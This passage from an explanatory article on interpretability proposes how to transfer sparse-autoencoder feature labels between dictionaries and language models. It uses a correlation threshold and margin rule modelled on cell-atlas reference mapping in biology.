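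Researchers can also add models to a finished dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze their dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model, much as scArches adds a study to a cell atlas. Two of the added models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B, did as well with the shared dictionary as with their own. For the six features checked, the added models also responded to the same kinds of text as the original four.

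Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run the same texts through every model. Two laboratories can't sequence the same cell, so they have to work out which differences in their data are technical rather than biological. A fixed set of benchmark texts would let any team compare its features with those in the reference.

Researchers have not agreed on a reference, which is the main obstacle to carrying labels across. Puri and colleagues used layer 20 of one model, while Ognev and colleagues used a late layer of four models with about a billion parameters each and trained their dictionary on English text. The features could also change if someone enlarged the dictionary. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gives a definitive list of features. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that common features would survive, but Ognev and colleagues'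 dictionary already has two separate features for the word "United".

A reference would also help least with rare features, which are often the hardest to reproduce, whereas cell atlases are especially useful for rare cell types such as tuft cells. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

A reference dictionary is therefore realistic now for the common features of one model at one layer. Between models, it is better treated as a source of candidate labels that still need testing. In either case, the annotator should copy the reference feature's identifier along with its label. If the reference contained a hundred features called "plural nouns", copying only the label would leave no record of which one a feature in each new dictionary had matched.

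### A rule for transferring a label

A transfer rule should compare activations on texts that nobody used to write the labels. For each new feature, let $s_1$ be its correlation with the most similar reference feature and $s_2$ its correlation with the next most similar. The new feature receives the first one's label and a link to its identifier if

$$s_1 \ge 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 - s_2 \ge 0.2.$$

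Otherwise, the annotator records it as "unmatched", with the reason and the nearest candidates. The two numbers are starting points to adjust for each pair of dictionaries. Each part of the rule guards against a mistake biologists have already encountered.

| Part of the rule | Biological failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | Methods called plasmacytoid dendritic cells B cells because the reference lacked the right type |
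| Margin over the second-best match | Without the right markers, FR-Match couldn't separate two related types of neuron |
| "Unmatched" outcome | Seurat had to give new rosehip neurons another type's label when the reference lacked them |

If the similarities in the earlier table were correlations, Y would get P's label. X would be unmatched because P and Q are almost equally good candidates, and Z would be unmatched because nothing resembles it. The annotator should still compare X with Y, since P is the nearest match for both and may have split into them.

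The margin between the best and second-best match should be based on activations because directions can be misleading in crowded parts of a dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match by direction, but at most 0.03 with the second-best. The most crowded features, whose second-best matches were closest in direction, had a higher correlation of 0.95 with their best match. A margin based on directions could therefore reject some of the most reliable matches.

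Sometimes the two best candidates have the same label. If both are called "plural nouns", the annotator can copy that description but should leave the link to an identifier blank, because the evidence supports the description but doesn't show which feature is the counterpart.

Activations alone can't justify a label such as "promotes singular verbs". For two dictionaries on the same layer, the annotator could also require Li's error to be at most 0.25. Between layers or models, the annotator would have to switch the feature off or amplify it and check the effect.

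To set the threshold and margin, researchers could remove one reference feature at a time and see whether its known counterpart is left unmatched or gets another feature's label. Zhang and colleagues tested FR-Match this way by removing cell clusters. Researchers would also need to score the transferred labels on new texts, because features can match well even when the original label is wrong. Li hoped to test whether matched features keep their names, but too few had names to compare.
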